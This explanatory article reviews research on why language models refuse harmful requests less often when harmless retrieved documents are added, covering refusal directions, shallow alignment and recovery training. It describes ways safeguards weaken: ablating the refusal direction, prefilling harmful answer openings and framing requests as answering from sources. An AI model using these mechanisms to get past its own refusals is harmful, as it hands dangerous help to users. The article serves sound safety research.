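# Why language models refuse less when harmless documents are added to the prompt

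## What makes a model refuse, and what do added documents change?

A large language model is a program that generates text. Developers of chat assistants train these models to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as violence or fraud. A refusal here means a response that declines a request because the request is harmful.

Many products search a collection of documents for passages related to a user's question and add them to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and they adopted it because it supplies current facts and reduces invented ones. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models with and without retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Harmful answers became markedly more common with the paragraphs in eight of the models, and most of those answers followed paragraphs that contained nothing harmful. Researchers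 disagree about why harmless documents have this effect.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The prompt is the text already in the sequence when the answer begins.

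A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. It refuses a harmful request when the words of an apology are more probable than the words of an answer. Some products add a guardrail, a separate model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, but the language model itself has no such classifier.

A model turns a prompt into probabilities by passing its tokens through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used in many of these experiments). At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that carries information to the next layer. The layer updates this activation in two ways. One update uses only the token's own activation. The other, called attention, brings in information from earlier text by taking a weighted average over the token itself and the tokens before it. The weights sum to one, so giving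 more weight to one passage leaves less for the others. A harmful request can influence later tokens, including those of the answer, only through attention.

### Safety training

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and so picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of information about dangerous things. Developers then fine-tune the model. They start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on prompts paired with the responses they want, making those responses more probable. Next, in preference training, people or other models compare alternative responses to the same prompt, and developers train the model to produce the preferred kind more often. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses the comparisons to train a scoring model and then trains the language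 model to produce responses that score well. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

Developers use different methods to make models refuse harmful requests. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists the methods used for the five models tested. Qwen2.5 had supervised training followed by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a scoring model. Gemma 3 had supervised training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mistral-7B's developers relied on standing instructions and self-checking. All five models refused less often once they could search for documents, so a quirk of one method is unlikely to be the cause.

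### The refusal direction

Safety training leaves a trace in the activations that researchers can measure. The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran a model on each, and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt. (A chat prompt does not stop where the user's words stop. A few fixed marker tokens follow, which show that the user's turn is over and the model's turn begins, and the recordings came from these.) Call the mean activation on the harmful instructions μ and the mean on the harmless ones ν. The refusal direction is the difference between them:

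*r* = μ − ν

An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and *r* is the arrow from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. Each layer and each marker token gives a slightly different arrow. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best on another set of prompts.

The arrow controls behaviour. Adding *r* to a model's activations during harmless requests made the model refuse them. One model refused a question about the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the component along *r* from every activation largely stopped refusals in models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. The result held in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues later made the addition permanent. In Yi-6B-Chat,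 refusals of harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell only from 99.6% to 97.7%.

A single direction is probably too simple an explanation of refusal. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, cite several later works that found additional directions and more complex structure. Even so, an experimenter can measure the strength of an activation along *r* and compare it with and without documents in the prompt.

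The direction also seems to be mostly a product of fine-tuning. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared directions across saved training versions of the open model OLMo-3, using their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions that separate moral from neutral text had almost settled by the end of pretraining and survived fine-tuning with one moderate rotation. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest precursor in the pretrained model. This suggests that a model has a working representation of right and wrong before it is trained to refuse, and that refusal is a later, narrower addition.

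### Recognising harm is separate from refusing

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The model refused the harmful prompts but not the harmless ones, so the direction might represent either harmfulness or refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

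Zhao and colleagues then ran a causal test. They appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, so that the model had to judge the request instead of complying or refusing. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "no" to "yes". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "no", though the same push makes a model refuse when it is given the request alone. So a model's rating of a request as harmless or harmful can differ from its decision to comply or refuse.

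Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found this separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions lie close together around the twelfth layer and diverge in the late layers. Chua and colleagues also trained models so that activity along either direction would produce activity along the other. The average success rate of deliberate attacks on Llama-3.1-8B then fell by more than three quarters, which is some evidence that the gap between the directions matters in practice.

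Models sometimes recognize a harmful request and still answer it. *SafeDepth*, a 2026 paper on skipping layers to save computation, reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts led to a harmful answer even though their activations at layer 20 already fell on the dangerous side of the line. "Recognize" here means only that a simple statistical test on the activations can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it does not imply understanding.

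Changing the form of a prompt can widen the gap between detecting harm and refusing. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight models the same harmful requests, either as conversation or alongside software tools the model could call. Harm was easy to detect from the activations in both settings, but the models needed a much stronger harm signal to refuse when tools were present. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed each request into a short set of vectors from which the original wording could still be reconstructed. Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 62.8% to 10.9%, and its activations moved away from the refusal direction.

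Neither experiment added documents to a prompt, so neither can settle what documents do. Based on their results, documents might weaken the signal that a request is harmful, or they might leave that signal unchanged but make it less likely to cause a refusal.

### The two prompts

Most of the evidence on added documents comes from comparing a plain prompt, which contains an instruction and a question, with a RAG prompt, which adds documents between the two. An and colleagues ran a keyword search over about 20 million passages of English Wikipedia, each at least 1,000 characters long, and added the five best matches to the prompt. This put at least 5,000 characters of text between the instruction and a question that might be a single sentence.

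The RAG prompt differs from the plain prompt in three ways. It is far longer. Much of it concerns the subject of the question, because the search picks passages on that subject. It also instructs the model to use only the documents, whereas the plain prompt instructed it to rely on its own knowledge. An and colleagues kept the wording as similar as they could, but an instruction to use documents makes no sense when there are none. Any of these changes could weaken refusal, and comparing the two prompts alone cannot separate their effects.

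The cause is therefore in dispute. Yu and colleagues concluded that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself", and attributed it to a change in behaviour that retrieval triggers. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fixed in advance which web page each model would read, and concluded in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* that the loss depends on how closely the page relates to the request.

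Better-controlled designs vary one element at a time. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave models the same harmful questions under four conditions. The models received no documents, a set that included an answer-bearing document (one containing the requested information), on-topic documents that lacked the answer, or off-topic documents, which were harmless texts on unrelated subjects. For a question about explosives, the Wikipedia article "Blast wall" was on-topic and "Arboretum" was off-topic. Swapping on-topic for off-topic documents changes the subject matter but leaves the length and the instruction much the same.

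Documents also make refusals harder to count. A model told to use only the documents may decline because they don't contain the answer, which involves no judgement of the request. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue for separating this kind of refusal from real unwillingness, since the model might well have complied if the documents had been better. A study that counts every "I cannot answer" as a refusal will overstate how safe the model is.

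### What counts as benign context

Benign context is added text, on-topic or off-topic, that neither contains the harmful answer nor is written to manipulate the model. This excludes poisoned documents, which an attacker plants in the collection so that the search will find them, and injected instructions, which are commands hidden in a document in the hope that the model will obey them as if they came from the user. Research on RAG security has studied both at length, and the US standards body NIST classes both as attacks. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's taxonomy describes attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. With benign context, the user asks a harmful question in plain words, and the documents are ordinary ones that nobody has tampered with.

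A document from a respectable source can still contain a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also took their answer-bearing documents from Wikipedia, and An and colleagues found harmful answers in 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs that their search returned. Whether a document is benign depends on the question, since an article that answers one harmful question may be off-topic for another. A model can copy harmful content from an answer-bearing document, but if the documents are benign, it has to draw on its stored knowledge or put innocent facts to harmful use to produce such content.

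### The proposed causes

There are five proposed explanations, and more than one may be true. The shallow safety alignment explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response, so a prompt that makes another opening more likely than an apology can undo most of the refusal. The attention dilution explanation is that added text reduces the share of attention given to the harmful request, which would let less of the harm signal reach the end of the prompt. The training mismatch explanation is that developers ran safety training on short prompts without documents, and refusal carries over poorly to prompts of a different shape. The task framing explanation is that an instruction to answer from sources leads the model to treat the request as a reading and summarising task instead of weighing whether to help. The topical activation explanation is that text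 on a subject makes the model more likely to use its own stored knowledge of that subject in its answer, even when the text leaves out the harmful part.

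## How much refusal is lost when harmless documents are added?

The loss of refusal is large in some models and close to zero in others. An and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically, on models released in 2023 and 2024. The effect was less consistent in later experiments, which used newer models and tighter controls.

### Eleven models with and without documents

An and colleagues collected 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing test sets and put each one to the eleven models with and without the five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. The questions cover 16 categories of harm, from grave ones such as malware and physical violence to fairly mild ones such as personal financial advice. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the share labelled unsafe is the unsafe-response rate. This rate measures refusal only indirectly, because a response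 can also be safe if the model gives a harmless answer or finds nothing useful in the documents.

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the questions without documents and to 9.2% with them. Some of the retrieved paragraphs contained a harmful answer, so An and colleagues separately measured the questions for which none of the five paragraphs did. Llama-3-8B's rate on those questions was still 7.9%. The table gives the unsafe-response rates for all eleven models, starting with the largest rise between the first two columns.

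| Model | No documents | Documents without a harmful answer | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
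| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Paragraphs with a harmful answer had a stronger effect than those without one in every model. But they were rare, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses occurred when the paragraphs contained no harmful answer.

That figure depends on sorting the paragraphs correctly. An and colleagues counted a paragraph as harmful only when two models agreed, and then removed false alarms by hand. Both steps make it more likely that a harmful paragraph was labelled harmless than the reverse. But the error would have to be very large to explain Llama-3-8B's 7.9%. If the mislabelled paragraphs were as potent as those labelled harmful, about a quarter of the sets labelled harmless would have to contain a harmful answer.

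Adding documents also increased the number of categories in which Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses from seven to all 16, including misinformation and adult content. Other models given the same documents became less safe in different categories, so the documents' content cannot be the whole cause. With documents, models gave unsafe responses to many of the same questions as before, and to others they had previously answered safely.

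An and colleagues also read a sample of the unsafe responses that followed harmless paragraphs, and found two patterns. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, a model was given a paragraph on why people deny climate change and how to counter them, and it wrote a misleading speech promoting denial. In others, the model supplied harmful information that appeared in none of the paragraphs, although it was instructed to use only those paragraphs. An and colleagues did not report how common each pattern was.

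### The three exceptions

Zephyr, Gemma and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed little or no rise in unsafe responses, for different reasons. Zephyr is a version of Mistral with its safety training removed. Even without documents, it gave unsafe responses to more than a third of the questions, so it had little refusal to lose.

Gemma looked safe because it was bad at using documents. An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma declined to answer 22.2% of them, often on the mistaken ground that the paragraphs contained nothing relevant, while no other model declined more than 4.7%. A model that often misses answers in documents will also miss harmful ones. When the paragraphs contained a harmful answer, Gemma's unsafe-response rate was more than four times its rate without documents.

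A model can be good at answering from documents and still keep nearly all of its refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77.8% of the harmless questions correctly, the best score of the eleven models, and its unsafe-response rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% when harmless paragraphs were added. An inability to use the documents therefore cannot explain its low rate. Model size may also help. The unsafe-response rate rose much less in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 than in the 7-billion version, although the gap between the two sizes of Llama-3 was modest.

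### One document is enough

An and colleagues then varied the number of paragraphs. A single paragraph noticeably changed behaviour, and the unsafe-response rate tended to rise as they added more. Each extra paragraph makes the prompt longer and adds more material on the subject of the question, so either the length or the added material could explain the rise.

The instruction also changed when the documents were added, which complicates the comparison. An and colleagues partly checked for this with a third version of the prompt, in which they told the models to use both the documents and their own knowledge. The unsafe-response rates were nearly the same as when the models were told to use only the documents, so the ban on outside knowledge is probably not what weakens refusal. But in both versions they still told the models to work from documents, and that instruction could have its own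 effect. Testing this would require adding the documents without mentioning them in the instruction, or at least keeping one neutral instruction throughout.

### Separating the answer from the subject

An and colleagues used paragraphs selected by a search engine, so they could sort them only afterward. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves. They picked Wikipedia articles containing information that someone could misuse, and had a Claude model write harmful questions whose answers were in those articles. They tested five open models on 346 of these questions in 20 categories, from fraud to chemical weapons. Each model received every question under four conditions: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with on-topic articles, and with off-topic articles. They kept a question only if another model found that the on-topic articles contained no part of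 the answer.

A response counted as unsafe when at least two of three automated judges labelled it so. Answer-bearing articles produced the highest unsafe-response rate in all five models. The effect of on-topic articles depended on the model:

- In Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, the rate was about the same as with no documents, or lower.
- In Phi-4-14B, it was slightly higher but still very low.
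- In Qwen-2.5-7B, it was clearly higher.

Off-topic articles gave the safest responses overall.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also checked how often a response contained the specific information requested, separately from whether a judge called it unsafe. With the answer-bearing article, the share rose from 6.4% to 41.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.0% to 90.7% in Ministral. The questions concern details from particular articles, so part of this rise comes from the article supplying details that the model never learned, rather than from less refusal. With on-topic articles, the share fell from 25.7% to 8.7% in Gemma. It barely changed in Qwen, from 15.9% to 17.3%, even though more of Qwen's responses were unsafe. This suggests that much of the additional harmful material was not the exact answer.

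For example, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when the prompt contained no documents. With on-topic articles, it responded that the documents did not contain the information, but then listed steps anyway. With off-topic articles, it responded only that the documents did not contain the information.

These results are hard to reconcile with the rise that An and colleagues found in eight of eleven models. Several differences between the experiments might be responsible. The five models are newer, and their developers may have trained them better. The on-topic articles passed a stricter check, so they gave the models less usable material than paragraphs that only had to avoid being labeled harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out questions about legal and medical advice, where a helpful summary of sources can easily count as a violation. Nobody has run both sets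 of questions on the same models, so we don't know how much each difference matters.

### Why the off-topic result is ambiguous

Adding off-topic articles lengthened the prompt but made the models safer, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that long context alone does not weaken refusal. There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion.

The off-topic prompts may not have been very long. Indira Saravanan and Fraser capped each article at 12,000 characters but did not keep total length equal across conditions. In the one example they print in full, the on-topic articles total about 34,000 characters and the off-topic ones about 8,000, with one off-topic article only 32 characters long. If this example is typical, the off-topic prompts were perhaps 2,000 tokens long, which current models handle easily.

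The more serious problem is that some of the safe responses were refusals for lack of information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a Claude model to sort the refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic articles and even more common with off-topic ones. When Phi-4 was asked about a violent method from a particular book, it refused because of the potential harm and suggested where to get help. When the same question came with gardening articles, it replied that the documents did not mention the book.

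Both responses count as safe, but a model told to use only documents about gardening has no material for answering questions on any other subject.

The same thing happens with harmless questions. When An and colleagues replaced the relevant paragraphs with random ones, Llama-3-8B's share of correct answers to ordinary factual questions fell from 65.2% to 0.3%, though it presumably knew more of the answers than that. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) also reports that unhelpful documents can make models decline questions whose answers they know. So the safety of the off-topic condition may come mostly from the instruction. Giving models off-topic documents along with permission to use their own knowledge would test this, but neither An and colleagues nor Indira Saravanan and Fraser tried it with harmful questions.

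Sorting refusals by reason is imprecise. Two people checked 100 of the labels, and each agreed with the Claude model about 85% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved responses that opened like a refusal for lack of information but then answered the question from general knowledge. Some responses gave both reasons, that the documents lacked the information and that the subject was inappropriate. An approximate split is still more informative than a single count of refusals.

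### Disagreement among safety judges

All these rates also depend on the automated judges. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared their three judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. LlamaGuard and WildGuard scored 0.66 with each other. ShieldGemma scored 0.47 and 0.48 against the other two, only moderate agreement.

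The judges differ partly because their developers defined harm differently. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material. It flagged 0.2% of responses to questions about fraud, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%. On assault and battery, ShieldGemma flagged 26.0% and LlamaGuard 8.2%. On a test set with many fraud questions, ShieldGemma would therefore rate the same model as safer than WildGuard would.

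An and colleagues relied on one judge, which agreed with a second judge on 85% of responses. The 15% disagreement is larger than the rise in most of their models. A judge that errs equally often with and without documents cannot create a difference between the two, but one that errs more often when documents are present could, for instance because responses that quote a passage about weapons look more alarming than they are. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that the three judges generally showed the same pattern across the four conditions even when they disagreed about single responses, so the direction of an effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

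### Refusals that increase with context

Added text does not always reduce refusal, and the clearest counterexamples come from prompts far longer than those described so far. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling software tools. They gave each agent harmful tasks to perform with simulated tools and padded the prompt with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. In the main experiment, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

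Padding affected the four models differently. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started near 80% and fell, but the text of the paper reports a fall to half that rate, while the abstract reports a fall to about 10%. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the prompt neared the model's maximum length, then rose sharply. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested.

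Padding made both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok less capable. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved over the same range, from 80% to 40%, so its additional refusals don't show that it became more careful. Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero, and it also became unable to complete the harmful ones, so fewer refusals did not mean more harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the additional refusals, and they question whether a refusal rate measures safety when the cause of the refusals is unknown.

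Random tokens also don't represent real documents well. Hadeliya and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast with fiction, Wikipedia and textbook passages related to the category of harm, and descriptions of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful work with fiction in the prompt than with related passages. One would expect the opposite if text on the subject weakened refusal, but the score combines willingness with skill, and skill was falling quickly.

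Models sometimes refuse more often as the prompt gets longer, even when the request is harmless. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) put up to 512,000 tokens of a fictional reference book about invented star systems, guilds and creatures into the prompt. He then asked questions with a false premise, such as whether a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide when the book gave 412 thousand. The right response is to correct the number. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer with 2,000 tokens of the book, but it declined 89.6% of the time with 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose, with some dips, from 15.4% at the shortest length to 78.8% at the longest. The three other models also declined more often at their longest setting than at their shortest.

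Asking about the width of an imaginary star is harmless, so these are not safety refusals. The models apparently could no longer find the fact and replied that they lacked information. The same thing could happen with a harmful question in a long prompt, and the model would then look safer only because it could no longer find the answer in its documents.

Harmful documents can also make a model refuse harmless questions more often. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3-8B received harmless questions along with sets of retrieved passages. Its refusals hardly changed when all the passages were harmless, but rose steeply with the number of harmful passages. One harmful passage among three doubled the rate. The model therefore reacts to harmful material in its documents. Harmless documents contain no such material, so any effect they have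 on refusal must have another cause.

### Current frontier models

No public evaluation of a current frontier model appears to isolate the effect of harmless documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists tests of harmful requests made in a single message, over a conversation and to the model working as an agent. It lists long context only as a capability, and no test compares the same harmful requests with and without documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises the same three kinds of test. As an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but agents differ from chat assistants in too many ways for this result to show the effect of documents.

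OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests taken from real use and to harmful requests made to agents. OpenAI also estimated how often an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would break its content rules across a representative mix of conversations. Some of those conversations presumably included documents, but an average over all of them does not isolate the documents' effect.

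*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) comes closest to testing this on frontier models. It found that 15 of them generally refuse harmful requests stated outright but refuse less often when they have to infer the aim from a long prompt. That is a different problem, because a plain question to a RAG system leaves the model nothing to infer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the test questions would break the providers' terms of service. The best evidence on leading commercial models is therefore still the 2025 paper by An and colleagues, which found conflicting results for two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

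### What an explanation has to fit

The experiments so far put five constraints on any explanation:

- **The loss is partial.** Even with documents, more than 90% of Llama-3-8B's responses were safe. Documents seem to tip the balance on some requests and leave refusal intact on most.
- **It can begin with a single paragraph.** An explanation that needs a very long prompt cannot account for this.
- **Models given the same documents react very differently.** Something in how developers train a model must therefore matter, and a theory about documents alone will fail.
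- **The subject of the documents matters in at least some models.** Qwen's responses were more harmful with on-topic articles than with off-topic ones, and Nawal and colleagues also found that relevance matters when they varied the web page an agent reads. How much of the gap reflects a judgement of harm is unclear, because off-topic documents also produce refusals for lack of information.
- **Length has no single effect.** At 100,000 tokens and beyond, refusals rise in some models and fall in others, while the ability to do the task often collapses. Results from such prompts say little about five paragraphs of Wikipedia.

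## Is refusal fragile because it rests on the first words of the answer?

Chat models begin their refusals in very few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

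Qi and colleagues argue that refusal depends mostly on these stock phrases. If their explanation, shallow safety alignment, is right, the model behaves later in a response much as it did after pretraining.

### Where safety training changes the model

To locate the effect of safety training, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, the version that has had only pretraining. Both models received the same harmful instruction and the same first part of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues then measured how far apart the two models' next-token probabilities were, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position *k* in the answer it is

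*D*(*k*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)]

Here *P*(*v*) is the chat model's probability for token *v*, *Q*(*v*) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

As an invented example, suppose only two next tokens are possible. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 99% and 1% and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.5. If the chat model gives them 60% and 40% and the base model gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005.

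In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence between the chat model and its base model was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

Other researchers have found the same concentration in the first tokens. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) compared base and chat models on 100 samples and found the largest differences over roughly the first ten tokens. A simple linear adjustment to the model's output reproduced most of the difference at those positions. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of 50 harmful requests. All of them began with the token "I", and 96% with "I cannot fulfill".

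Fine-tuning does not have to produce this pattern. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that the divergence stayed high well past the fifth token in models trained on responses with structured reasoning. That measurement used refusals instead of harmful answers, so part of the divergence may reflect a new style of refusing.

### A refusal opening is nearly enough

To test whether this divergence matters, Qi and colleagues used base models, which have had no safety training. On their own, the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues began each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. With only "I apologize", they fell to about 14%.

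Base models are trained on much ordinary writing in which an apology like this leads to a refusal, so they continue the apology with a refusal. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such an opening likely.

A second experiment tested whether protecting the first words of the answer preserves refusal. Developers often fine-tune a chat model for a particular job, and this can weaken refusal even when the training data are harmless. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training with a penalty on large changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Gemma lost almost no refusal even without the penalty.

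*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that, after harmless fine-tuning had weakened refusal, starting the response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" substantially reduced harmful responses without retraining. A fixed phrase contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the fine-tuning had not removed whatever the model needed to complete a refusal.

Opening words also affect responses that have nothing to do with safety. In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems was longer when it began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it began with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers chose the first word themselves.

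### Why training stops at the opening

Part of the reason is that refusals appear only at the start of responses in the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Nobody writing these examples would naturally start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse.

Preference training has a similar gap, because it scores responses that the model itself produces. Once the model opens with a refusal almost every time, it almost never produces a harmful opening, and so there is almost nothing to penalise further on. The arithmetic allows this. The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

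P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Pushing the first factor close to zero brings the product close to zero too, even if the second factor is still 1. Such a model scores well in training, but it would complete the harmful answer every time if something else supplied the first token.

During preference training, developers also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, to protect its other abilities. Gu and colleagues point out that this penalty favours changing a few early tokens over changing the whole response.

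*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also explains why nearly all of the learning in refusal training happens at the start of the response, where the base model would not have refused on its own. Supervised training raises the probability *p* of each token in the example response, and the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives "I" a 2% probability as the first word of its response. Then 1 − *p* is 0.98. Once the response reads "I cannot fulfil your", the base model may already give "request" a 95% probability, so 1 − *p* is only 0.05.

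Lyu and colleagues prove that supervised training and direct preference optimisation both change late tokens very little if the base model is almost certain of each one. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the probability of the next token rises sharply after the first few positions, for refusals and harmful answers alike, but levels off well below certainty. They argue that even 0.5 is high for open-ended text. The proof therefore describes an idealised version of real models.

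### What this predicts for documents

A prompt that asks for an answer from sources makes the model more likely to begin with a phrase such as "Based on the documents" or "According to the text" instead of "I cannot". If it does, it has passed the tokens that safety training changed most, and a refusal is then unlikely. The Qwen responses that begin with a statement that the documents lack the answer, and then supply it, would fit this explanation.

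An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the opening. Let *p* be the chance that a response to a harmful request opens with a refusal, and *q* the chance that a response that opens differently turns into a refusal later. If a response that opens with a refusal always remains one, the chance of compliance is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Suppose adding documents lowers *p* from 99.7% to 92%.

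| | Compliance without documents (*p* = 99.7%) | Compliance with documents (*p* = 92%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery is rare (*q* = 5%) | about 0.3% | 7.6% |
| Recovery is common (*q* = 80%) | 0.06% | 1.6% |

When recovery is rare, a drop of less than eight percentage points in refusal openings raises compliance about as much as An and colleagues measured in Llama-3-8B. When recovery is common, most of that increase disappears. Nobody has measured *p* or *q* for that model in this setting, so the resemblance is only an illustration.

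Shallow alignment can explain why a model fails to correct a small shift in its opening, but the shift itself needs another cause, such as task framing. In the table, compliance rises about 27-fold in both rows because recovery scales both columns by the same amount. If *p* had stayed at 99.7%, compliance could not have exceeded 0.3%, even with no recovery.

An average fall in *p* may also include very different changes on individual requests. Suppose the software always picks the most probable token and there is only one alternative to a refusal opening. A request still gets a refusal if its chance of a refusal opening falls from 99% to 70%, but switches to the alternative every time if that chance falls from 60% to 40%. Documents could then eliminate refusals on borderline requests and have no visible effect on the others, which would fit the partial loss that An and colleagues found.

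### Training a model to recover

If weak recovery is the problem, training a model to recover should reduce the damage. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse straight away. The other half, it received the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to break off and refuse. The resulting text reads oddly because it changes course mid-thought, but it covers a situation that ordinary training data leave out. Qi and colleagues also included harmless instructions paired with the model's original responses, so that it would keep its usual behaviour.

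They then tested how often the models continued a harmful answer that someone else had started:

| Length of the harmful start | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as expected if the training affected more than the first words of the answer. In a standard comparison of general helpfulness, evaluators preferred the model's responses to those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8%.

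Another of their tests was closer to an accidental bad start. They drew responses under many different random-sampling settings, which sometimes produces an unusual opening without any change to the request. The original model gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the instructions, and the retrained model to 11.3%.

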